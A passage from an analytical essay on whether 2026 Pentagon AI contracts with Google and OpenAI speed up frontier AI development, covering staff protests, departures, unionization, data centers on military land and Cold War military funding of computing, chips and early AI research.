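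Many employees saw a repeat of the fight over Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, but the numbers were quite different.

| | 2018, Project Maven | 2026, classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Main letter at Google | More than 4,000 signatures | More than 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Other letters | A petition aimed at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees; about 250 Google researchers |
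| Departures | Several | At least four from Google and one from OpenAI |
| Google's response | Did not renew the contract | Signed the contract |

The 2018 count comes from Truthout's *Google Employees Resign Over Artificial Intelligence Contract With Department of Defense*, and Fortune (2018) described the wider petition. The signature counts for the 2026 letters can't be added together because many people may have signed more than one letter. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the Pentagon deal the day it received that letter.

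The drop from 4,000 signatures to 1,000 doesn't prove that Google's staff had become more comfortable with military work. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs had also weakened employees' bargaining power, and Google could point to competitors that had accepted similar terms and to what had happened to Anthropic.

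In a joint letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI staff asked both companies to keep the two limits that Anthropic was defending. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures in March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000. OpenAI had signed its own deal by then.

### Who left

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Android phones, left Google in June. Mayrhofer told colleagues that the Pentagon deal had made his departure "unavoidable" (Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026)).

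Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined to work on AI for electrical grids, and she objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, the BBC also spoke to people who were leaving.

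Five known departures are too few to slow a company the size of Google or OpenAI much, especially since phone security, robotics and electrical grids are not closely related to training the next language model. But the number of departures may matter less than who leaves. Turner argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because progress depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought that losing ten of them, or even one, might be enough to change the company's mind.

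Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Within a day or two, Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal. Dean left in August to start a company. Turner acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon, so it should not be counted as a departure over Pentagon work.

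### Did the protests delay Gemini?

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August 2026, and some company sources partly blamed low morale (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Their account is the only direct evidence that staff discontent slowed a frontier model, and it doesn't separate anger about defense work from other complaints.

Employees had many other complaints. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the model was late because Google had failed to prioritize coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, long before the classified deal, and described working 60-hour weeks. Employees mostly attributed the departures of well-known researchers to rivals' offers, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich when another company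 went public.

Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, is unlikely to have left Google in protest against military work, because he went to OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms two months before Google did. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, joined Anthropic in the same week. He could have preferred its position on military AI, but Nolan's sources didn't give that as a reason. In any case, a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic slows one developer and helps another, so frontier research as a whole may lose nothing.

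A strike could do more damage than staff moving to other employers, because strikers would stop working. In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for union recognition and threatened "research strikes", in which they would refuse to work on Gemini. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 percent of one union's members at DeepMind backed the bid, but the laboratory's staff as a whole had not voted. If 300 people stopped work on Gemini for four weeks, Google would lose about 23 person-years of work. Biddle describes a much smaller stoppage, in which Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the deal.

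On November 12 two unions asked a British government committee to let them trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn expected the vote soon and put the number of staff covered at 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. If that right covered only custom military work, Google could reassign the work with little effect on Gemini. But the Pentagon uses Gemini, so an employee could reasonably claim that improving the general model is military work too. A right that broad could slow frontier research considerably.

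### Data centers on military land

Developers need large data center sites with a lot of electricity, and many Americans don't want to live near one. A University of Pennsylvania poll found that about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area in August 2026 (cited in Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Military bases have spare land, and some are close to major power lines. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, for example, high-voltage equipment sits immediately outside the fence (Edwards Air Force Base, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*).

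In October 2025, the Air Force offered to lease land at five bases. It wanted commercial data centers there and might buy services from them (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). The offer covered about 3,100 acres, with leases of up to 50 years for projects that cost more than $500 million and use at least 100 megawatts of power (AVweb, *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*). If each AI chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.5 kilowatts, 100 megawatts can run about 67,000 chips.

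The Army is further along, having chosen two companies in March 2026: the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies will pay to build and run the sites. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gives target dates for starting operations of fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and 2029 at Dugway, but the leases were not yet final.

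李's *以土地换算力* cites a Financial Times report that each site will cost about $2 billion and that the Army will receive computing power in exchange for its land. Neither builder is a frontier developer, but Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that they can sell the remaining computing power commercially, so a frontier developer could rent it. Together the two sites would cost about as much as one week of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026.

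In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, with a deadline of January 18, 2027. It will reject any plan for a data center without a power plant, and builders must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). A private power plant could spare a builder the wait for a grid connection, but it also has to be designed, financed and built.

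The research gain from military land is the time it saves in opening a data center, which is much less than the data center's whole output. If a developer could open the same data center on private land in three years, and building on a base cuts that to two, the military has added one year of computing. If the base also takes three years, the military has added nothing except perhaps cheaper land. Military land could still become the largest accelerant on the list if private sites get harder to find, but no one has yet shown that building on a base is faster.

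### Engineers placed with military units

Under OpenAI's February 27 update with the Pentagon, the company's engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", The Intercept found. These settings include the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyber operations. An engineer there might connect a model to a planning system and work out why the model keeps confusing two ports.

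The number of engineers is not public. Two at each of the 11 combatant commands would make 22 people, equal to 0.4 percent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026. They would cost $11 million a year at the $500,000 each assumed earlier. The effect on research would be even smaller if OpenAI hired new people for these jobs, because installing a model for a customer takes different skills from designing the next one.

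Military work could slow safety research without slowing the development of more capable models. OpenAI promised to keep security-cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended, "in the loop" on this work. A researcher working on a problem at a military headquarters for a month can't test an unreleased model during that time. That is a reason for concern, but OpenAI has given no figures that would show whether safety research is being slowed.

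### The reputation of a defense contract

The funding rounds of February 2026 give little support to the idea that a defense contract could persuade investors and corporate customers that a developer is reliable. OpenAI announced on the day of its classified deal that it had raised $110 billion, but investors must have negotiated a round that size well before the signing. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, during its argument with the Pentagon, from some of the same investors, according to Bloomberg Government.

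Among consumers, the effect seems to have been the opposite. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store on the Saturday after Anthropic's deadline. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reported that the app had been climbing throughout February, from outside the top 100 to sixth by the middle of that week. The dispute therefore probably explains the last few places better than the whole rise. App rankings also don't measure revenue, and serving free users takes computing power.

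### National rivalry

Defense ties could weaken support for slowing AI down. Once the military depends on frontier models, a proposal to pause their development can look like a proposal to disarm while China continues. Companies and investors already make similar arguments. OpenAI justified its Pentagon deal partly by saying that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. An executive at KKR, which invests in CyrusOne, said when the Army chose CyrusOne that the "global AI race" would depend largely on who builds infrastructure fastest.

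Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, and it predates the classified deals. Google cited geopolitical competition when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. Defense contracts may therefore be more a result of rivalry than a cause of it. Better evidence would be a legislator's switch from supporting a slowdown to opposing it because the military relied on the models.

Appeals to rivalry with China don't always win public support. Supporters of data centers often mention China, yet opposition to local projects rose sharply in the four months before the August poll. A government that treats AI as a strategic weapon also has more reason to restrict it. In June 2026, export controls temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, an outcome developers don't want when they stress their models' importance to national security.

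### Secrecy, publication and hiring

When a model fails for an ordinary customer, the developer can often study the failure and correct the next version. This is harder on classified networks, because a developer can't correct even a serious error if it doesn't learn about it. OpenAI has cleared staff, so The Next Web (2026) overstated the problem in OpenAI's case when it said that nobody outside the Pentagon can see what a model does on these networks. But Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

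Secrecy could also restrict hiring. The US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, while frontier developers recruit worldwide. A developer can limit the problem by assigning classified work to a separate team and letting everyone else work on the general model.

The effect on publication is harder to find. Classified work could stop a researcher from publishing a useful method, but developers already keep many methods from competitors for commercial reasons. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. The restriction was in her contract with Google, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for it.

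### Help with protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run almost for free. Intelligence agencies could help a developer prevent such theft, for instance by warning it that a foreign hacking group has targeted its staff, or by trying to break in themselves and reporting what they find. The 2025 agreements allow briefings on threats, but the published language contains nothing about protecting weights.

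Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the government and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were offering ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. The measures could include protection against theft, but that is a guess.

Better protection against theft wouldn't necessarily make research faster. A developer keeps its own copy after a theft and can continue its work, while the thief makes a sudden advance. Preventing the theft preserves the developer's lead and slows its rival. Strict security also slows the developer's daily work, because researchers who need permission to open a file run fewer experiments.

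### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. Each was to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year, according to press reports. Together that is about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work, so the direct loss to their companies is negligible.

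Any larger effect would come through contacts between executives and officers. An executive who hears an Army commander complain about a slow planning process might ask his company to build a tool for it, and the commander might then prefer that company's tool. This conflict of interest is worth watching, but it would affect what a developer sells more than how fast it trains new models. OpenAI's $200 million agreement came three days after the ceremony, which looks bad, but the Pentagon must have been negotiating it for some time before Weil put on the uniform.

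## How Cold War defense spending built the computer industry

From the end of World War II until about 1960, the US government paid for most of the country's electronic computing, and most of that money came from the military. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the government's share at roughly three-quarters. The sums were small next to those for missiles and aircraft. In 1950 the government spent only $15 million to $20 million on computing, but that was enough to dominate a field in which companies were reluctant to invest.

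Reluctance to build computers was reasonable, because nobody knew who would buy them. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes the problem in *Military Roots*, a chapter of his book *Creating the Computer* (1988). Senior engineers at IBM, then the leading maker of punched-card office machines, advised the company to stay out of a government computer project and adopt other people's inventions once they had proved important. Howard Aiken, who designed calculators at Harvard, doubted there would ever be enough work for more than one or two electronic computers.

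The Army paid almost $800,000 for ENIAC, an early electronic computer meant to calculate artillery firing tables. At least 19 government-funded projects produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011), which draws on Flamm's research.

### Whirlwind

The most expensive of these early projects began as a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy gave MIT $75,000 to study a simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and then approved $875,000 to build it. Jay Forrester, the graduate student in charge, found that the usual analog machinery was too slow, so he switched to a digital computer, Whirlwind. It had to work in real time, reacting to each of the pilot's movements before the next one, and no company sold a digital computer that could do this.

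The cost soon alarmed the Office of Naval Research, which had taken over the project. For fiscal year 1949, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the office's budget for mathematics research. It received $1.2 million, or about 65 percent of that budget.

Forrester's group defended Whirlwind by proposing much grander military uses for computers, including missile guidance and air traffic control. Its *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948) outlined a 15-year research program costing $2 billion. The Navy was not persuaded and cut the budget, and in 1950 a review panel found that Whirlwind had no suitable mission. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. The Air Force wanted a defense against Soviet bombers, which required a computer that could follow many aircraft at once. The Air Force provided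 about $600,000 of the $900,000 that MIT spent on Whirlwind in fiscal 1951.

Historian Paul Edwards, who wrote *The Closed World* (1996), argues that computerized air defense began with academic engineers rather than military demands, though military money and the Cold War drove it forward (Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*). That fits the 1948 forecast, which the engineers wrote before the Air Force wanted their machine. Edwards also calls the armed forces "the single most important driver" of computer development until the early 1960s, in a passage of the book read aloud on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023).

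Whirlwind's most valuable product was magnetic-core memory. Earlier computers stored data as sound pulses traveling through mercury, which were slow to retrieve, or as charges on unreliable cathode-ray tubes. Forrester used tiny magnetic rings, each magnetized in one direction to store a 1 or in the other to store a 0. The computer could go straight to any ring without waiting for other data to pass by. By 1953 Whirlwind could reach any item in its memory in nine millionths of a second. Core memory remained the dominant kind until 1973.

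The Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. MIT later collected $25 million in royalties on nongovernment sales of core memory, one of Whirlwind's components. That was more than the military had spent on the entire machine, although much of the money came years later, when a dollar bought less.

### SAGE and IBM

The Air Force turned Whirlwind into the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of 23 centers for detecting and tracking bombers. Radar stations sent their readings to a center over telephone lines. The center's computer combined them and displayed each aircraft on a screen, where an operator could select it with a light pen. A second computer served as a backup. The Air Force finished the network in 1963, at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion.

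IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million, or about $9 million per computer. IBM rented out its first electronic computer, the 701, for $20,000 a month, so the 19 it had built by 1954 would have brought in less than $4.6 million a year. During the 1950s, more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing came from the Air Force, mostly for SAGE but also for work on the B-52 bomber, according to Noble, in *IBM Research Center*. The Air Force's share of IBM's total revenue was smaller because IBM also had its punched-card business.

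Thomas Watson Jr., who was taking over IBM from his father, understood that SAGE would pay for the company to learn mass production. He later recalled working harder for the contract than for any other sale. He agreed to build a factory based on a handshake with Forrester, according to the online *History of Computer Communications*.

IBM applied what it learned from SAGE to civilian products. In 1954 it announced two commercial computers with core memory, the 704 and 705. SAGE also contributed to SABRE, the airline reservation system that IBM marketed in 1964. Both systems had to give users in different places the same current information. A travel agent in Dallas had to see at once that an agent in Boston had sold the last seat on a flight, much as two radar operators had to see the same bomber in the same place.

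SAGE also trained people. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, wrote much of the software and then handed the work to a new nonprofit, the System Development Corporation (SDC). In the mid-1950s SDC had 700 programmers, more than all its rivals combined, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 had left for other businesses. SDC had a policy of not matching higher salary offers, because it saw itself partly as a university for programmers.

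SAGE was a disappointment as a defense because, by the time the Air Force finished it, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop. But IBM kept its factories and experience. Kenneth Olsen, a Whirlwind engineer, had founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which he said was based entirely on Whirlwind's technology.

### Computers for the codebreakers

The NSA dates from 1952, but the Army and Navy codebreakers who preceded it were already buying computers. In 1945 the Navy feared losing the engineers who had built its wartime codebreaking machines. It asked National Cash Register, which had manufactured many of the machines, to keep making them, but the company wanted to return to office equipment. Two naval officers then tried to start a new firm. After 17 companies and various individuals refused to invest, they found a backer with Navy connections, and the Navy bent its rules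 to give the firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), contracts without competition.

In 1947 the Navy ordered a general-purpose computer, Atlas, from ERA. Until then it had bought a special machine for almost every kind of code, and it hoped one programmable computer would be cheaper. Atlas cost about $500,000 and was fully operational within a week of its delivery in December 1950. A year later ERA received permission to sell a civilian version, but it built only one. Codebreakers could manage without an operating system or documentation, but the civilian machine also lacked both, which made it unusable for a customer such as an insurance company. ERA built 20 of the successor, which also began as a Navy project. Through 1952 the company accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the value of US computer sales.

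ERA's technology reached far more civilian customers through IBM. ERA had developed the magnetic drum, a rotating cylinder that stores data on its surface, and licensed its patents to IBM. The IBM 650, the first mass-produced computer, used a drum. IBM sold about 1,800 of them, mostly to customers who did no codebreaking. When IBM was deciding whether to develop the 650, it had forecast sales of only 250, and the 50 it expected the government to buy helped convince it to go ahead.

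The NSA later concentrated on the fastest machines. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* points out that the agency was the main funder of what became known as supercomputers through the 1950s and 1960s. The NSA describes itself as a "silent partner" of the computer industry and says many commercial product lines grew out of designs for its own use. It gives the example of Harvest, a codebreaking computer that it developed with IBM and used from 1962 to 1976.

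Other NSA research had less civilian value. In the late 1950s the agency spent $25 million, more than the whole cost of Whirlwind, on Project Lightning to develop much faster electronics. Part of the work was on switches that operate at extremely low temperatures. IBM continued this research, partly with NSA money, but such switches never replaced ordinary chips in commercial computers.

Britain hid its wartime Colossus codebreaking machines until the mid-1970s, which kept that work from helping anyone else. The US military was more open about computing in general. It let the mathematician John von Neumann's team at Princeton publish the design of a computer that the Army and Navy had helped fund, and laboratories from Illinois to Sweden built copies. The Navy also gave ERA's engineers reports on other government projects. ERA's survey of computing technology, written for the Navy, was published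 in 1950 and became a standard industry handbook.

### Chips for missiles and the Moon landing

A private company invented the integrated circuit, or chip, and the government then bought it in large numbers. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments combined several electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor in 1958, with little military research money. His employer wanted a product it could sell to the military, and Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize.

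The first big customer for chips was NASA, a civilian agency. In 1962 it chose chips from Fairchild, a California company, for the prototype of the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. The Air Force soon chose chips for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. FedTech (2018) cites the researcher Anna Slomovic, who credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production.

The Apollo and Minuteman programs could tolerate prices that would have ruined a maker of office equipment. In April 1962 the Apollo team ordered 200 Fairchild chips at $29.10 each. It had also ordered 64 from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each, and EEJournal reports that those still hadn't shipped when Fairchild was delivering from stock. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. By 1965 Minuteman had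 overtaken Apollo as the largest consumer of chips.

Light, reliable parts were worth almost any price in a missile. The guidance system of the later Minuteman III cost $510,000, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024). At $30 each, 1,000 chips would have made up only about 6 percent of that.

Early sales mattered because manufacturers learned by making chips. Each time a company doubled the total number it had ever produced, its cost per chip fell by 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent, the cost after *n* doublings is:

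cost per chip = starting cost × 0.75ⁿ

Suppose a manufacturer has made 12,500 chips and each now costs $30 to make. If government orders bring the total to 200,000, output has doubled four times and each chip costs about $9.50 to make. A calculator company can then afford chips it would have rejected at $30. The government has paid the high early prices while the manufacturer learned to make chips for less, and later customers benefit.

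Mowery's figures show how quickly those customers arrived. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from the government's share of total sales.

| Year | US chip sales | Government share | Government purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | $0 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million | $36 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million | $264 million |
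| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million | $963 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million | $1,872 million |

The government's share fell throughout, but its purchases kept growing until at least 1974. Private demand simply grew much faster.

The Pentagon also shaped the industry through its purchasing rules. It bought from young companies with no record of military work, and it required a second manufacturer for each chip in case the first ran into trouble. A company that wanted a contract therefore had to teach a competitor how to make its product. This probably reduced individual firms' profits somewhat, but it spread knowledge through the industry and increased competition.

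### The government's shrinking share

The government's share of computer makers' research spending fell similarly. These figures, from Flamm's later paper, cover all federal funding, not only military funding.

| Period | Federal share of computer makers' research and development |
|---|---|
| 1950s | About 60% |
| Mid-1960s | About a third |
| 1975 | 22% |
| 1980 | 13% |
| 1990 | 6% |
| 1997 | 0.4% |

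Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still paid for about 35 percent in 1963. The share fell sharply only in the late 1960s, and even then the dollar amount kept rising. By 1966 the federal government had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the United States.

Even after this decline, the government remained the main customer for the most powerful computers and a major funder of university research, including the AI laboratories supported by ARPA, DARPA's predecessor. But a company with an idea for an ordinary business computer no longer needed military funding to build it.

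### Would business have paid for it anyway?

Some historians trace the industry mainly to office machines. *Computing the American Way* emphasizes that IBM, Burroughs, National Cash Register and Remington Rand all had roots in the office equipment boom of the late nineteenth century. They already had factories, sales staff and customers with payrolls to process. In 1947, several years before SAGE, the insurance company Prudential signed a contract for a UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. When Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM heard about it, he was furious and told his engineers to design something better within a week.

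IBM's experts made a related argument when the government sued the company for monopoly. In *Historical Narrative The 1950s* (1980), the economists Richard Mancke, Franklin Fisher and James McKie emphasize the help that manufacturers gave their customers. If a paper mill's managers had no idea how to use a computer, IBM trained them, supplied software and helped with programming. The price of the machine covered all of this, so the mill could predict its costs. IBM had an interest in crediting its success to good service, but ERA's failure to sell its undocumented computer supports the argument. ERA had excellent engineers because of military funding, but it hadn't learned how to serve a business.

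Military work could also delay commercial work. In late 1949 IBM started an experimental computer for business users. When the Korean War began, the company moved engineers from that project to the "Defense Calculator", which became the 701. The 701 reused some of the experimental computer's technology, but the business machine did not reach customers until 1954.

The argument that the industry could have developed without defense funding is strongest for semiconductors. Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 because its parent company, AT&T, wanted a better switch for the telephone network. The Pentagon later paid for about a quarter of Bell's transistor research in the 1950s. Private buyers bought almost no chips in 1962 but accounted for 45 percent of sales in 1965. Without Minuteman and Apollo, they might have started buying only a few years later, although those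 programs helped bring prices down to what private buyers would pay.

The objection is weaker for computers. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built ENIAC, founded a company in 1946 to sell computers to businesses. The idea was sound, but they ran out of money. To raise cash, they built a small computer for a missile company for $100,000, but it cost them $278,000 to build. In early 1950 they sold their firm to Remington Rand. The sale shows that private money was available by then, but far less than the Air Force was about to spend.

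Core memory is a harder case because at least two other people, An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA, were working on the same idea in 1949. Someone would probably have developed it without Forrester, but not necessarily without the military, since Wang's laboratory built computers for the Navy and Air Force.

Without defense spending, businesses would almost certainly still have bought computers eventually, but Flamm's evidence suggests that they would have waited considerably longer, especially for real-time computers. Nobody can reliably estimate how much longer. In the early 1950s, no airline would have funded Whirlwind for the chance of a better reservation system a decade later.

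### Forman and the direction of research

Military money also influenced what scientists worked on. In the best-known version of this argument, *Behind Quantum Electronics*, the historian Forman (1987) argued that military patrons greatly expanded American physics between 1940 and 1960 but also redirected the discipline toward techniques and devices that served national security. Quantum electronics, the field in his title, produced the laser.

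In an MIT lecture, *Cold War Classroom*, Kaiser (2020) cites figures showing that the military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. A funder with that large a share can shape research without giving orders. If it pays for ten projects on microwaves and one on the theory of gravity, professors will hire more students to study microwaves, and those students will later teach what they know.

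The percentages alone can't prove that the military changed the direction of physics, because a patron could pay for nearly everything and let the scientists choose what to study. The Office of Naval Research did support some basic mathematics. No one can observe the physics that Americans would have done with civilian money, though there would certainly have been less of it. But Forman's argument can hold even if the military didn't reduce any kind of research, because physics could have grown in every direction and still grown much faster in the directions the military preferred.

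Computing fits his argument well. Air defense gave Whirlwind a new purpose after the original flight simulator project had been forgotten, and codebreaking set ERA's early priorities. This redirection did little harm to civilian users at first because they wanted much the same things as the military, such as reliable parts and faster core memory, which worked as well for payroll as for radar.

By the 1970s military and civilian needs had diverged. Military chips could survive more heat and vibration than commercial ones, but they often performed worse because the Pentagon took so long to buy them. In 1980 the Pentagon started a program to develop faster military chips. It was budgeted at slightly more than $200 million over six years, but it took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. By then commercial customers dominated the market, and the Pentagon could no longer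 set the industry's direction by offering to pay.

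## Cold War funding of AI research and how the present compares

Private customers took over most of the chip market within a decade, but AI had almost no customers, and the US military remained its main funder into the 1990s. Private money helped start the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College on making machines simulate intelligence, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped organize it. IBM soon lost interest, and the National Research Council describes an internal IBM report from about 1960 that argued against broad support for AI. Meanwhile, the Air Force paid for almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a theorem prover that many people regard as the first successful AI program.

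### The Information Processing Techniques Office

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962. According to Van Atta's history of the agency, the office was officially concerned with techniques that might help with command and control, meaning how commanders follow events and direct their forces. J. C. R. Licklider, its first director, argued that better command systems would need AI, which he defined broadly enough to include proving theorems, recognizing patterns and understanding ordinary language.

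IPTO concentrated its AI money on MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, and soon added Stanford. MIT's AI project had started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine. Under IPTO, MIT's Project MAC had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. The project mainly studied time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly between them.

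*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes an office with a director, a few program managers and one or two secretaries. The office could approve a proposal in weeks, sometimes days, and gave at least three of its favored laboratories generous contracts, renewed every three years. DARPA commissioned the book and stopped paying before Roland and Shiman finished it, and Roland says he reached his own conclusions. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie, told an interviewer that ARPA asked no questions about its grants in the 1960s: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with."

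This freedom let researchers follow a problem wherever it led. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which joined the favored group in 1966, built a mobile robot called Shakey. To move a box into another room, such a robot has to plan how to reach the box and then find a clear path to the door. SRI's planning software, STRIPS, outlasted the robot. At Stanford, IPTO took over much of the funding of DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. The project took almost ten years and led to "expert systems", programs that apply rules learned from human specialists. The laboratories also trained many of the people who later taught AI elsewhere.

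The arrangement invited favoritism. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found few complaints about this, even from researchers whom ARPA didn't fund. They were more concerned that large contracts for a few laboratories could leave too little money for others with different ideas.

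### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1969, amid public anger over the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that limited the basic research the Pentagon could fund to work of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation to pay for the rest. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with "Defense" added to its name.

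According to the National Research Council, AI funding at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly shrank at first. But IPTO had to justify it differently. Larry Roberts, who ran the office at the time, recalled extra paperwork and a shift toward development work, which was easier to defend. In submissions to Congress, his staff emphasized the possible impact of AI research and left out the theory. For instance, they might have described a professor's research on machine planning as a step toward better supply convoys.

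Robotics suffered more. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical report on AI for a British research council, with especially sharp criticism of robots. A Pentagon panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of the field, which hurt SRI. Lighthill may get too much of the blame. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist who later ran IPTO, said the report had no effect in the United States.

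George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, pushed much harder for practical results. He expected every proposal to explain what was new about the idea and how he would know it was making progress. When AI researchers told him they were too busy to write proposals, he concluded that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". *Transforming computer technology* (Norberg, O'Neill and Freedman, 1996), a history of IPTO, puts basic research at about 60 percent of the office's spending in the early 1970s. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed, while total spending stagnated in a period of high inflation.

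DARPA's speech program gives some support to both Heilmeier and his critics. In 1971 IPTO committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. The goal was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems. Heilmeier thought the program had missed its benchmarks, and Licklider thought it had met its main objectives. DARPA ended the program without funding the planned second stage.

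Two students in the program, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile tried a statistical method. Their system would choose between phrases that sound almost the same, such as "ice cream" and "I scream", partly by calculating which was more likely to follow the words before it. The Bakers moved to IBM, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997, 26 years after the original program began, Dragon released dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary. It would probably have taken longer without DARPA, but IBM supported the work during some of the years when DARPA had stopped funding it.

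### Strategic Computing

AI funding returned on a much larger scale in the 1980s. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion, or nearly $3 billion in 2026 prices, on its Strategic Computing program. Japan had announced a plan in 1981 to build computers with human intelligence, and President Reagan was expanding the defense budget.

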